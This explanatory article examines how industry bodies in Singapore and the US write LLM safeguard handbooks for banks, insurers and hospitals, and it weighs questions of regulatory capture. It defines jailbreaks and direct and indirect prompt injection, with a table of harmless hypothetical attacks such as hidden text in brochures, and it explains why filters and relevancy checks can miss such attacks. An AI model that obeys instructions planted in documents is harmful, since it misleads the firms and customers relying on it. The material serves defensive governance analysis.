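# Trade associations as standard setters for language-model safeguards in banking, insurance and healthcare

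## What are sector handbooks for language models, and what must they guard against?

A sector handbook for language models lists the safeguards that firms in one industry should apply when they use a large language model (LLM). An LLM is a model trained on text that produces text, code or tool calls in response to instructions. Banks use LLMs to summarise documents and write software, insurers use them to answer questions about policies, and hospitals use them to draft clinical notes. The laws and supervisory rules that cover this work mostly set out principles, such as treating people fairly, keeping their data secure and being able to account for a decision. Handbooks, some of which are called frameworks, playbooks or guides, specify what a working system needs to meet these principles.

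Trade associations, which the firms in an industry fund and govern to act for them, write many of these documents, and adoption is formally voluntary. One example is the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025), which covers guardrails, the technical or procedural measures that limit what an LLM system takes in, puts out or does. Guardrails have to deal with many kinds of failure, from invented facts to biased lending. Deliberate attacks differ from other failures because the attacker can also read the handbook.

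### What a firm deploys, and which parts it controls

Suppose a policyholder asks an insurer's chatbot whether a burst pipe counts as flood damage. The insurer's software first puts a system prompt before the question. This prompt contains the insurer's standing instructions on the chatbot's job and limits, and the policyholder normally never sees it. The software then searches the insurer's files for relevant passages, such as two clauses of the policy, and adds them to the text, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The model answers from the combined text. One filter may screen the question before it reaches the model, and another may screen the answer before it reaches the policyholder. Some filters look for fixed phrases, some score the text statistically, and some are a second LLM with its own instructions.

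If the insurer connects the model to its claims database, the model can output a tool call. The surrounding software executes the call and adds the result to the text, which the model then processes again. An LLM system that takes actions through tools, such as making a payment or changing a record, is called an AI agent. A textbook chapter from the publisher Manning follows a claims assistant that begins as a simple policy chatbot. By its fourth version, it accepts customers' images and can mark a claim as ready for an adjuster. An attacker who fools the first version only gets a wrong answer, but one who fools the fourth can get a claim moved forward.

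The insurer in this story is a deployer, meaning a bank, insurer or hospital that puts a model to use. The developer is the company that trained the model. Deployers control the system prompt, the choice of documents, the tools and most of the filters, but they have little say over the training. The Association of Banks in Singapore divides a system's life into five stages and aims its advice at the last three, from bringing a model in-house to daily use, because developers mainly manage the earlier design and data-gathering stages.

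How much a deployer controls depends on what it bought. FINRA's *Understanding Generative AI and Prompt Injection Fundamentals*, a guide from the body that oversees US brokerage firms, describes small firms as typically using a vendor's finished product, with the vendor managing the security controls. Such a firm may be unable to meet a requirement to adjust the model's safety settings, because the vendor may not expose any. In that case, it can only ask the vendor questions and limit what the product can access.

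### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Three kinds of attack recur in the handbooks. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to break its own rules, chiefly those its developer instilled in training. A direct prompt injection is user input that overrides the deploying firm's instructions to the model. An indirect prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in a document, email, web page or tool result that the model reads and follows. In an indirect attack, the user may be an innocent employee, and the attacker may never access the firm's systems.

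The cases below are hypothetical and harmless.

| | Bank | Insurer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | A customer sets up a role-play, and the chatbot writes an insulting poem that its training should have led it to refuse | A policyholder puts a request into a simple cipher, and the claims assistant replies with crude jokes | A visitor invents a long story, and the information desk's chatbot starts to swear |
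| Direct prompt injection | A customer talks a chatbot out of the bank's mortgages-only instruction and obtains a cake recipe | A policyholder gets the assistant to print the insurer's confidential notes on tone of voice | A patient gets the booking assistant to answer in verse, against the hospital's instruction to be plain |
| Indirect prompt injection | A supplier hides white-on-white text in a brochure, and the bank's summary of it opens with praise for the supplier | A garage hides a line in a repair estimate, and the claim summary leaves out the garage's opening hours | A prankster edits a public web page, and the hospital's research assistant ends its digest of the page with a pun |

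Sources define "jailbreak" differently. *Adversarial AI Frameworks* (2024), from FS-ISAC, a centre where financial firms share information about cyber threats, uses the word only for a sustained state in which an attacker's later requests get through without any further trick. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classes a jailbreak as one kind of direct prompting attack, its term for any attack by the system's main user. FINOS (2026), an open-source foundation for finance, treats jailbreaking and direct prompt injection as the same thing, as did *LLM01*, an older entry in OWASP's widely used list of software risks.

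The difference affects who can fix the problem. A developer can train a model to refuse to write insults in any setting, but only the bank knows that its mortgage chatbot shouldn't answer questions about cakes. A developer's good score on jailbreak tests is therefore little evidence that the chatbot will follow the bank's own instructions. A requirement to "test for jailbreaks" can also be met without testing for attacks that arrive through documents.

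That route probably deserves the most attention in these three industries, because they rely heavily on documents from outsiders. FINOS says hidden instructions could arrive in emails, customer feedback forms, third-party market reports and uploaded documents, and could bias decisions such as loan processing and fraud assessment. The attacker does not need to break in, because, as FINRA points out, prompt injection misuses a system that already has legitimate access to the firm's data.

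### Why a model has no reliable way to tell instructions from data

Older technologies had the same weakness, and engineers fixed it. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how the telephone network once carried control signals on the same line as the voice, so a caller could operate the switch by whistling the right tones. Signaling System 7, a standard from the 1980s, stopped this by moving the control signals to a separate channel.

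Databases had a similar problem. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a surname, and the database executes it. Programmers now prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance and pass the typed text separately, so the database cannot interpret it as a command.

In December 2025 David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, explained why no equivalent exists for current LLMs. The author, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, starts from what a model computes. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and estimates which token is likely to come next:

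P(next token | all tokens so far)

The model processes the system prompt, the user's question and the retrieved documents as one sequence of tokens. Nothing in the calculation gives special authority to the part that the deployer wrote. Software can insert markers that label text as an outside document, but the markers are also tokens, and the model has only a learned tendency to respect them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates delimiters and role labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

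*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) contains a proof that better training cannot completely close the gap. Today's models convert instructions and data into points in one shared mathematical space, and prompt injection cannot be perfectly prevented unless the architecture enforces a separation between them. The proof does not apply to a future design that enforces this separation. It also does not estimate how often attacks succeed against a well-defended system, so a bank could still get the rate very low.

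Separation would not fully solve the problem either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats separation as an open research problem and adds that hostile data can do damage even when an agent follows no outside instruction. For example, if a fraudster changes the account number on an invoice, an agent can follow the bank's own instruction to pay it and still send the money to the fraudster.

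David C therefore recommends treating the model as a "confusable deputy", a component with privileges that an outsider can trick it into misusing, and focusing on limits that do not depend on the model. When an LLM processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's, so an assistant reading mail from strangers should have no access to the payments system. David C is critical of lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can always rephrase, and warns that an LLM may be unsuitable where a firm cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

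The 2026 edition of the OWASP list gives much the same advice. OWASP (2026), the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project, gathered the views of hundreds of specialists, who ranked prompt injection first. Yet according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, a ranking by recorded incidents alone would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP's explanation is that security teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if specialists overrated the threat. The case for limiting what a model can reach holds either way, because it follows from how the models work.

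### From principle to proof

A handbook has to turn a general aim into something an outsider can check, in five steps: principle, control objective, control, test and evidence. For example, it might start with the principle "the system shall be secure" for a bank whose assistant summarises incoming email and can also start payments.

The principle alone gives a bank little specific guidance. The Association of Banks in Singapore includes "secure and resilient" among the qualities that a bank's AI principles may contain, but the phrase is too general for any bank to object to or for an auditor to fail a bank on. FS-ISAC's *Responsible AI Principles* is similarly general.

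A control objective states what a safeguard must achieve, but not how. The *Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey* comes close to supplying one for this case: the model should be able to use untrusted content for information without letting that content change its goals, permissions or tool policies. For the bank, this means that nothing written in an incoming email may cause a payment. Mushahwar and Rippe (2026), in *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, advise US financial firms on a framework from the Cyber Risk Institute that contains 230 control objectives. KPMG describes it as a supplement that adapts NIST's general framework for AI risk to finance.

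A control is a specific measure that the firm puts in place to meet the objective. The bank might use one of the Singapore handbook's controls, a tool that screens what users type before it reaches the model. It would have to extend the screening to email, because the danger here arrives that way. Or it might disconnect the payment tool whenever the assistant is processing outside mail. This second control works even if an attacker fools the model completely, but an employee then has to start each payment by hand.

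The fourth step is a test. Red teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail, and its usual measure is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

Suppose the bank's testers plant hidden instructions in 200 emails and none of them triggers a payment. A system with a true rate of 1.5 per cent would produce that result about one time in twenty. This calculation assumes that the test emails resemble the ones real attackers will send, which nobody can promise.

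Evidence is the record that lets someone outside the team check all this. It covers which version of the model the testers attacked, when, with what material and with what result, and what the bank changed afterwards. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation rather than an industry body, asks for evidence of regular penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) in its security criteria for financial products. It also wants LLM products evaluated against known threats such as prompt injection. This evidence can become outdated, because FINOS warns that a provider may alter a model without telling its customers, in which case earlier tests no longer describe the model in use.

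### The kinds of body that write handbooks

Trade associations share the work with several other kinds of organisation, and the names give little help in telling them apart.

In the United States, a sector coordinating council brings together companies and associations from one part of critical infrastructure, such as finance or health care, to deal with the government on security. Its members often include trade associations. An information-sharing centre has a narrower role. Its member firms warn each other about attacks, and some centres, including FS-ISAC, also publish guidance.

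An open-source foundation develops software and documents in public, for anyone to reuse. FINOS is a non-profit allied with the Linux Foundation. CIO Dive reported that its members include Citi, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and the chipmaker Nvidia, so companies that sell AI technology can belong to the body that drafts the safeguards for it.

A regulator can also convene a consortium in which the firms it supervises do much of the drafting with the regulator present. Project MindForge, which the Monetary Authority of Singapore supports, is an example. The firms still write from their own experience, but they know from the start what their regulator thinks of the text.

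Accreditation bodies inspect an organisation against a set of criteria and grant or withhold a seal of approval. The Joint Commission does this for US hospitals. HITRUST, an information security certifier with roots in US health care, does something similar for computer systems, and its AI security requirements include an entry on *Prompt injection*. An organisation that wants the seal has to produce evidence, which makes these criteria more binding than a trade association's advice.

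The members of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) are the chief insurance regulators of the US states, the District of Columbia and five territories, so it is not a trade association. Insurers pay it filing fees and comment on its drafts, but they have no vote. The officials who write an NAIC model bulletin on AI also license and examine insurers, and each of them can issue the text to the companies in their own state.

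## Who writes the handbooks?

Employees of large financial firms write most of the banking handbooks, usually with help from a consultancy and in contact with a regulator. In US healthcare, a much larger coalition took on the writing and then fell out with the government. Insurers have mostly joined groups that others started. Authorship matters because drafters have their own interests and because committees tend to write about what their members already know.

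### Singapore

Work on the Singapore banks' handbook began in January 2024. The Association of Banks in Singapore (ABS) gave the drafting to a working group of its data-management committee, with members from ten banks, including local banks such as DBS and OCBC and the Singapore arms of Citi, HSBC and JPMorgan. The group started from more than thirty uses of generative AI in the members' organisations and identified the most common risks.

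Four of the 14 risks the group identified fell outside data management, in areas such as cybersecurity and dealings with suppliers. It considered these beyond its expertise and recommended that other ABS committees take them on. So data specialists wrote the banks' handbook on guardrails and left much of the security work to colleagues.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which supervises these banks, took part from the start. Vincent Loy, a MAS assistant managing director, wrote a foreword calling the handbook part of an "industry self-help effort" and encouraging the whole industry to use it. The acknowledgements thank the consultancy Accenture for its "strong support" without stating who paid for that support. They name no consumer group, academic or independent security researcher. The ABS expected to keep developing the text and to contribute it to a larger handbook from Project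 MindForge.

MAS has much more control over MindForge. The law firm Linklaters traces the project to principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency that MAS issued in 2018. Between 2020 and 2023, MAS and a group of financial firms, consultancies and technology companies produced methods for applying those principles. MAS launched MindForge in mid-2023, at first with banks and their technology partners. The second phase ended in March 2026 with a detailed *Operationalisation Handbook*.

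Accounts of that second phase disagree on how many members it had. MAS's announcement, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), gives 24 for a list that ends with "other industry partners", so the number could cover everyone. Human Resources Online's *MAS unveils AI Risk Management Toolkit for Singapore's financial services sector* gives 34 members "alongside MAS". The names in Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Project MindForge* mostly settle the matter:

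| Kind of member | Number | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | 12 | 12 |
| Insurers | 8 | 20 |
| Capital market firms | 4 | 24 |
| Industry associations | 5 | 29 |
| Technology and consulting partners | 4 | 33 |
| MAS itself | 1 | 34 |

The figure of 24 counts the financial firms, and Fintech News Singapore reads the announcement the same way. The figure of 34 probably includes MAS, which would make the word "alongside" a small error. The four technology and consulting partners are Accenture, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The last three sell AI services to the kinds of firm the handbook advises.

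The consortium's membership list doesn't show who wrote which parts of the handbook. Singapore FinTech Association's *Managing AI Risk*, an event notice, credits an Accenture team with supporting the handbook's development. According to Linklaters, the consortium's "primary members" supply the illustrations of good practice, so their existing practices become the example for everyone else. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026) describes MindForge as an industry initiative led by MAS. MAS also has a strong influence over revisions, because it has said that future updates will reflect its supervisory expectations. A new workgroup of consortium members and other practitioners will continue the drafting.

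MAS held a public consultation on its own AI risk guidelines, which the handbook accompanies, but it mentioned no consultation on the handbook when announcing it. MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026, and they take effect a year later, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026).

Industry is also involved early in the next subject, AI agents. MAS was already developing safeguards for them with financial firms in July, Lim (2026) reported in *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents*. MAS plans to ask the financial sector in 2027 what further guidance would be useful, according to Tan (2026) in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*.

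### The United States

More organizations were involved in the US framework with 230 control objectives. American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks* describes a partnership between the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, a private-sector group, and a committee of 18 federal and state regulatory bodies chaired by a Treasury official. The council's 70-odd members include JPMorganChase, Mastercard and the American Council of Life Insurers. The council and the Treasury worked with that committee to set up an AI oversight group, which produced six documents, according to *Overview of the CRI Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a notice from ICI, the trade association for investment funds. The Cyber Risk Institute co-wrote the framework.

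The Cyber Risk Institute is a non-profit that grew out of the banks' lobbying organisations. A coalition of 31 firms and trade associations founded it in 2020 (*New Industry Coalition to Support Banks' Cyber Risk, Compliance Efforts*, ABA Banking Journal, 2020). The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks, led the coalition. Josh Magri, the Cyber Risk Institute's chief executive, previously oversaw regulatory and advocacy work at the Bank Policy Institute, according to a biography from ASIFMA, an Asian finance association. The board is made up of security and privacy officials from financial firms. *Financial sector's Cyber Risk Institute adds security veterans to board of directors* (Mitchell, 2023) reported that security chiefs from FirstBank, PNC and Morgan Stanley had joined.

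These people stood to gain from a common set of controls that every supervisor recognised, because it would reduce the time they spent on supervisors' requests. DTCC, a clearing house that helped found the institute, cites a survey in which financial firms' security chiefs reported spending up to 40 per cent of their time on such requests.

The technology vendor Persistent counts 108 institutions that shaped the framework. KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) puts the number at "more than 100", from credit unions and community banks to multinational banks and insurers, and credits NIST with a pivotal role. The group is broad, but some names recur. PNC's Deborah Guild chairs the coordinating council, PNC's security chief sits on the institute's board, and PNC's chief executive was an executive member of the oversight group, according to the U.S. Department of the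 Treasury's *Treasury Announces Public-Private Initiative to Strengthen Cybersecurity and Risk Management for AI*. The Bank Policy Institute, besides leading the founding coalition, supplies the council's vice-chair. A few large banks and their lobby group probably had more influence than the figure of 108 suggests, though there is no public record of who proposed which objective.

Consumer groups had a chance to comment earlier, in June 2024, when the U.S. Department of the Treasury asked for views on AI in finance generally and received 103 letters, some of them from consumer advocates. The Treasury released the framework as a finished text in February 2026 (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*). It had planned to release the other documents that month too, but the coordinating council released the last four in March (ABA Banking Journal,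 *FSSCC releases additional AI resources for financial institutions*, 2026). The Cyber Risk Institute offers the framework free on its website, next to its older cybersecurity standard, so the institute will presumably handle revisions.

FS-ISAC, the financial firms' information-sharing centre, released six papers together (FS-ISAC, 2024). Its AI Risk Working Group drew on FS-ISAC members' knowledge and existing guidance, including OWASP's list, to produce them. The member firms elect the board from among themselves, according to FS-ISAC's *Who we are*.

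### FINOS

FINOS, the open-source foundation, also drew its first authors only from member firms. American Banker's *Banker-led group shares advice on gen AI's hallucinations, other risks* lists people from Citi, Morgan Stanley, NatWest and the London Stock Exchange, working with Microsoft, its subsidiary GitHub and several smaller technology firms. Regulators had not yet seen the draft, but the foundation's director hoped they would use it to write their own standards.

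The text became a public open-source project in May 2025. *New Project Announcement* (Eberhardt, 2025) names five maintainers. Eberhardt, who leads them, works for the consultancy Scott Logic, and the others work for ControlPlane, Morgan Stanley, Citi and NatWest. Anyone can propose a change to such a project and watch the discussion, but the maintainers decide which changes to accept. A security researcher with a new attack to report could propose an entry without joining a committee or waiting for a consultation.

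Money still gives some members more say than others. FINOS's *From AI Principles to Executable Governance* (2026) announced a fund whose founding members are DTCC, Morgan Stanley, NatWest and the Canadian bank RBC. Outsiders can suggest new wording for the framework, but these four firms sit on the board that sets the fund's priorities and chooses which larger pieces of work it pays for.

### Insurance and healthcare

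None of the handbooks above came from an insurance association's own drafting committee. Insurers and their associations take part as members of wider groups. Singapore's General Insurance Association and Life Insurance Association belong to MindForge, and the American Council of Life Insurers belongs to the US coordinating council. Insurers joined MindForge only in its second phase. By then banks, technology companies, Accenture and MAS had written the project's first list of risks, so insurers were building on a framework made for banking.

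The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is the most prominent drafter in US healthcare. Its roughly 3,000 members include hospital groups, community health centres, technology companies, start-ups, medical societies and advocacy organisations. Brian Anderson, a former family doctor, co-founded CHAI in 2021 and runs it. He says its working groups include 1,000 people. The fullest account of CHAI is Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*.

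CHAI gets its funding from the organisations it advises. Fierce Healthcare obtained an agreement in which founding health systems, including Duke, Mayo Clinic, Stanford and Johns Hopkins, pledged $1.25 million. One start-up told the outlet that some young companies share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee. Those terms are not public, which is awkward because CHAI also recommends companies to its members.

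CHAI, a coalition with no authority over hospitals, has also worked on AI guidance with the Joint Commission, which accredits and inspects them. The Health Sector Coordinating Council, the counterpart of the finance sector's council, is a separate body.

### Who is missing

Bank customers and patients have the least say in the handbooks, although a successful attack may expose their data or distort a decision about them. Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, raised the general problem in 2026 when it commented on a draft report about how financial firms should adopt AI. The draft came from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. Better Markets' response, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argues that such consultations mostly attract the regulated industry and its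 vendors. It urges the board to seek out consumer, labour, civil-rights and community-banking groups. The handbooks' drafting groups are narrower still, since most are open only to members or invited participants.

Small firms are better represented in some places than in others. Community banks and credit unions took part in the US framework, and the Singapore FinTech Association took part in MindForge. But a small firm can rarely spare an employee for months of meetings, and an association's representative has to speak for hundreds of different businesses.

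Independent security researchers are the most surprising absence, because they often find new attacks. Their work reaches the handbooks indirectly, through sources such as the OWASP list, but this takes time, and the drafters decide what to keep. Drafting groups could include a wider range of people. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium List of participants* includes a University of Surrey academic and a member with no employer listed, alongside people from banks and technology groups. Two British regulators chair that consortium.

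### Do the authors write rules that suit themselves?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its own regulation to its advantage. Large firms could do this by writing requirements so demanding that only they can afford to comply, or so loose that they already comply.

The second danger looks more serious for the banking handbooks. In discussing the Financial Stability Board's draft, Better Markets warned that a voluntary menu could become a document that "validates whatever an institution was already doing". The Singapore texts are open to the same objection because they draw on their members' current practice. Better Markets also pointed out that such guidance is most developed where the firm's interests match the public's. A bank has a strong reason to stop a hidden instruction that sends its money to a thief, but less reason to look for one that makes its system turn down a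 deserving loan applicant, because the applicant suffers most of the harm and may never find out.

Evidence for the first danger is weaker. Firms that make little use of AI have less to do under the US framework, and the Treasury presented the full set of documents as especially helpful to small and mid-sized institutions. Small banks may still struggle with the framework, but the drafters tried to limit the burden.

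The organizations that write the handbooks also have different interests. Consultants benefit when a text is detailed enough that firms need help with it. KPMG's guide to the US framework ends with a section on KPMG's own services, which presents the firm's part in the drafting as a qualification. Banks want their vendors to do more of the work. Morgan Stanley gave vendors requirements from the early FINOS draft and discussed building the controls into their products. Microsoft, itself a vendor, had helped to write that draft. These differences make a simple conspiracy unlikely, but they don't protect people who have no part in the drafting, since banks and vendors can still agree to leave a cost with customers.

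Some drafters also lobby. Two of them responded to the Financial Stability Board's consultation, both under the title *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The Cyber Risk Institute asked the board to cite its framework and to put less weight on explaining exactly how a model reaches a decision. FINOS, itself a neutral open-source group, urged the board to encourage lists of risks kept by such groups. Both requests can be defended, and the institute is right that nobody can fully explain the output of a large model. But a regulator that adopts the industry's framework also adopts its drafters' choices about what to leave out.

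Deployers belong in the group because they know how these systems work in practice, which is the usual reply to the charge of capture. Regulators and academics rarely see how a bank connects a model to its records, and the ABS working group could draw on dozens of real cases. But that expertise doesn't justify having almost nobody else in the group, because people who run a system don't necessarily know how to attack it or what it's like to be affected by its mistakes.

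### The dispute over CHAI

The most public fight over capture began with a late-2023 proposal by CHAI's leaders for a national network of "assurance labs" to check AI products before hospitals used them. Anderson later spoke of roughly 30 labs. Biden administration officials promoted the idea, and in 2024 two senior officials from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) joined CHAI's board as non-voting members.

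Opponents saw a conflict of interest because some of the labs might belong to large hospital groups, and CHAI's leadership included people from Google, Microsoft and Mayo Clinic. The venture capital firm a16z, which backs health start-ups, was among those who argued that big companies would gain control of who could enter the market. In June 2024 Republican lawmakers warned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) against handing its work to groups like CHAI. Both officials on CHAI's board left the following month.

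The Trump administration took up the argument in October 2025. KFF Health News' *HHS Declares Coalition For Health AI Won't Squeeze Out The Startups* (2025) summarised a Politico report in which officials described CHAI as a possible "cartel". According to Gizmodo, Jim O'Neill, the deputy health secretary, objected that nobody should feel compelled to submit their work to competitors for analysis. He and the head of the FDA then wrote in the Washington Examiner that HHS would not let any private group act as a regulator with implicit government backing. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, praised their article and warned of a "regulatory cartel", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation*.

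Anderson replied that CHAI has "no regulatory mission or role", that its frameworks are voluntary and that start-ups and small providers are among its members. He also told Fierce Healthcare that CHAI had met officials at the government's request.

By then CHAI had already dropped the labs, the critics' main target. It did so early in 2025, after hospitals said they needed more help monitoring AI already in use, but it announced no change until June. The worry about gatekeeping still had some basis. CHAI had started to vet companies that help hospitals oversee their AI, and one of them signed a certification agreement in October 2025. In February 2026 CHAI told these partners to stop describing themselves as certified. The officials had mostly warned about what CHAI might become, and they said little in their published remarks about harm it had already done. Fierce Healthcare's sources had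 nearly the opposite complaint, that CHAI kept changing its plans and delivered too little.

The dispute coincided with the loss of two important backers. STAT's *HHS wants to weaken AI coalition pushing for more regulation* (2025) reports that Amazon did not renew its membership and Microsoft began reviewing its own, though neither company linked its decision to the administration's attacks. Microsoft later left too. Anderson said no hospital group followed them.

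Defenders of industry drafting often cite the regulator's involvement as a safeguard. That argument is reasonable in Singapore, but in the CHAI case critics treated the same involvement as evidence of capture. The cases differ partly in who is accountable for the result. MAS issues its guidelines under its own name after a public consultation, so a firm that dislikes them knows who is responsible. HHS officials sat on the board of CHAI, a private coalition whose labs might have decided which products hospitals trusted, and a start-up that failed their tests would have had no obvious place to appeal.

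## How does the Singapore banks' handbook turn principles into controls?

The Singapore banks' handbook uses risks to connect principles to controls. A bank identifies what could go wrong with a particular use of generative AI, finds the guardrails that reduce those risks, and picks specific controls from a numbered list. This method suits ordinary failures such as inaccurate summaries, but it is much weaker against attacks because none of the risks the handbook lists involves an attacker.

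Under Control 1.1 of the handbook, a bank writes its own set of principles. The Association of Banks in Singapore suggests qualities such as valid and reliable, secure and resilient, and fair. Some of these are easy to trace to a control. "Valid and reliable" corresponds to the risk of inaccurate output. One guardrail against that risk is monitoring and validation, which includes Control 6.2. Under this control, the bank chooses accuracy measures and tests the model against them. "Secure and resilient" can't be traced to a control in this way because the nearest risk is data leakage, which the working group placed out of scope and assigned no guardrail.

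### From use case to control

The working group sorted the thirty-odd uses its members reported into seven categories: coding, translation, speech to text, document extraction and summarisation, content and image creation, knowledge management and search, and process optimisation. It then picked the 14 risks that mattered most for these uses from a list of generative AI risks that Project MindForge had already published.

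Ten of the 14 risks stayed in scope. Four concern the bank as a whole: staff who don't understand the technology, weak governance, too little human oversight, and no way for people to report a harmful output or get it corrected. The other six concern the model: hallucination (output with no basis in any source), insufficient accuracy, toxic output, biased output, overconfidence, and "model degradation from unexpected use", meaning unstable results when people use a system in ways nobody planned for.

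Nine guardrails address these ten risks. One applies across the whole bank, and the other eight to individual systems. The working group rated how hard each would be to put in place and broke each into numbered controls.

| Guardrail | What it involves | Difficulty | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise governance and training | Policies, an inventory of AI uses, staff training, risk assessment | Moderate | 8 |
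| Filtering and control | Limits on what goes into the model and what comes out | Lower | 6 |
| Customised model design | Retraining the model or changing the system around it | Higher | 8 |
| Red teaming | Deliberate attempts to make the system fail | Moderate | 5 |
| Prompt design | Standard instructions and worked examples for the model | Lower | 5 |
| Monitoring and validation | Measuring performance before and during use | Moderate | 3 |
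| Human-in-the-loop moderation | People checking some or all outputs | Moderate | 3 |
| User feedback and iterative improvement | Ways for users to report faults | Lower | 3 |
| User transparency and consent | Labels, disclaimers and watermarks | Lower | 3 |
| Total | | | 44 |

The total of 44 controls is a poor measure of the handbook's strength because the controls vary greatly in scope. Control 1.4 covers a bank-wide inventory of AI uses and an audit of each one with outside tools, while Control 2.6 only has a bank "explore" the settings of a content filter.

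A spreadsheet called the Excel Tool links use cases to controls. Its first and last sheets contain instructions and definitions. The three in between match use cases to risks, match risks to guardrails, and list the controls under each guardrail. For example, a bank that wants a tool to summarise its own technical manuals would look up document summarisation and find hallucination among the risks. The next sheet matches hallucination to the filtering and control guardrail, whose controls include Control 2.4, a check that the summary resembles the manual.

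ABS wrote the handbook for leaders and business users and the spreadsheet for the people who build, review and validate systems. It chose a spreadsheet so that banks could add controls and guardrails from their own experience. A bank can add a row for prompt injection, but nothing in the handbook's own list of risks would lead it to do so.

### How risk decides the number of controls

A bank should begin with the business problem, identify the category of use, and list the risks. It then judges their materiality, meaning how likely each risk is and how much harm it would do. The number and cost of the guardrails should be in proportion to that materiality, so a bank isn't expected to apply all 44 controls to every use.

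A simple internal tool may need only a few of the cheaper guardrails. A complex tool that deals with customers may need the full range, including expensive work such as retraining the model. The handbook is generally flexible, but the working group was firm that a bank shouldn't run a use case it can't afford to run responsibly.

Proportionality is sensible, because a bank that required expert review of even the most trivial summary would soon abandon either the review or the tool. Vincent Loy of MAS praised the handbook's proportionality in his foreword. But each bank decides what is proportionate according to its own appetite for risk, and considers only the risks it has identified.

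The case study on summarisation may also understate the risk of attack, because it rates a tool mainly by what the bank does with its output. Under its approach, summaries for everyday office work may carry very little risk, while those used in underwriting (deciding whether to lend) or customer identity checks carry a lot. But one of the everyday uses it lists is an office assistant that summarises emails. Anyone can email a bank, so a tool that strangers can reach directly could receive the lightest treatment.

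A careful bank could avoid this problem. The guidance on human review lists "data sources" among the factors that may determine how closely people supervise a model, and the inventory in Control 1.4 records where each system's data comes from. But the bank would have to make the connection to hostile documents itself, because none of the handbook's examples makes it.

### What the working group left out

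Four of the 14 risks are out of scope:

- Data leakages: the model's output reveals confidential or personal data.
- Lack of third-party accountability: the bank has little control over how an outside provider builds or changes a model.
- Unavailability of IP protection: the law may not protect what the model produces.
- Compliance over location: rules may restrict where a bank hosts a model or processes data.

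The working group considered these risks beyond its expertise and left them to other ABS forums, such as the standing committees on cybersecurity and on third parties.

Prompt injection and jailbreaking appear only as red-teaming techniques, not among these four risks or the other ten. They are in a list of six ways to write hostile prompts, but the list doesn't define them or distinguish direct from indirect injection.

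The handbook has banks start from a risk and then look for guardrails against it. They consider a technique such as prompt injection only after they have chosen red teaming, which the handbook ties mainly to toxic output and unexpected use. A bank that rates its email summariser as low risk may therefore skip red teaming and never consider prompt injection.

The handbook excludes data leakage from the risks it covers, but its filtering guardrail includes masking personal information, and privacy breaches are among the harms that red teams might look for. A bank that follows the handbook will therefore do something about leaks, but it won't find guidance there on whether it has done enough.

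Data specialists can reasonably decline to write security controls, since banks have security teams with their own rules, but under this division of labour both teams may miss prompt injection. The attack arrives as ordinary text, which a security team that scans for malicious software may not notice. The result can look like a poor summary, which a data team may attribute to the model's usual mistakes.

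### The controls nearest to attacks

Control 2.5 uses an input filter, which the handbook calls an "input quality assurance tool", to "screen user prompts before they are processed by ...". If the filter finds a problem, the system can reject the prompt, remove or replace the offending words, or have another LLM rephrase it. Rephrasing may work best against a jailbreak that depends on exact wording, though the rephrased prompt can keep its harmful meaning.

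Control 2.3 adds an output verification tool, which checks the model's answer before the user receives it. The tool can be the same LLM or a second one. The bank writes separate instructions for each kind of bad behaviour, so the tool's effectiveness depends on the bank's list. If the tool finds a fault, the system can refuse the request, generate a new answer or attach a warning.

Control 2.4 is a relevancy check, which measures how similar an answer is to its source material and flags any part that seems unrelated. ABS leaves the formula to the bank. A common choice is to convert each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and compare the directions of the two vectors:

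similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here *a* represents the summary and *b* the source, and a score close to 1 means that the two texts cover much the same subject. The score works well for detecting off-topic summaries but poorly for detecting small, important falsehoods, because "the company has debts" and "the company has no debts" can get almost the same score.

The five red-teaming controls cover the planning and running of tests:

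| Control | What the bank does |
|---|---|
| 4.1 | Decides which harms to look for, such as privacy breaches, biased or hateful content, copyright violations and misleading information |
| 4.2 | Builds a large set of hostile prompts, starting with simple ones and making them broader and more complex |
| 4.3 | Feeds the model unexpected data, or data unlike what it normally handles, before and after launch |
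| 4.4 | Considers measuring how well the model holds up, for example with a robustness score |
| 4.5 | Generates hostile prompts automatically, with an LLM or an outside tool |

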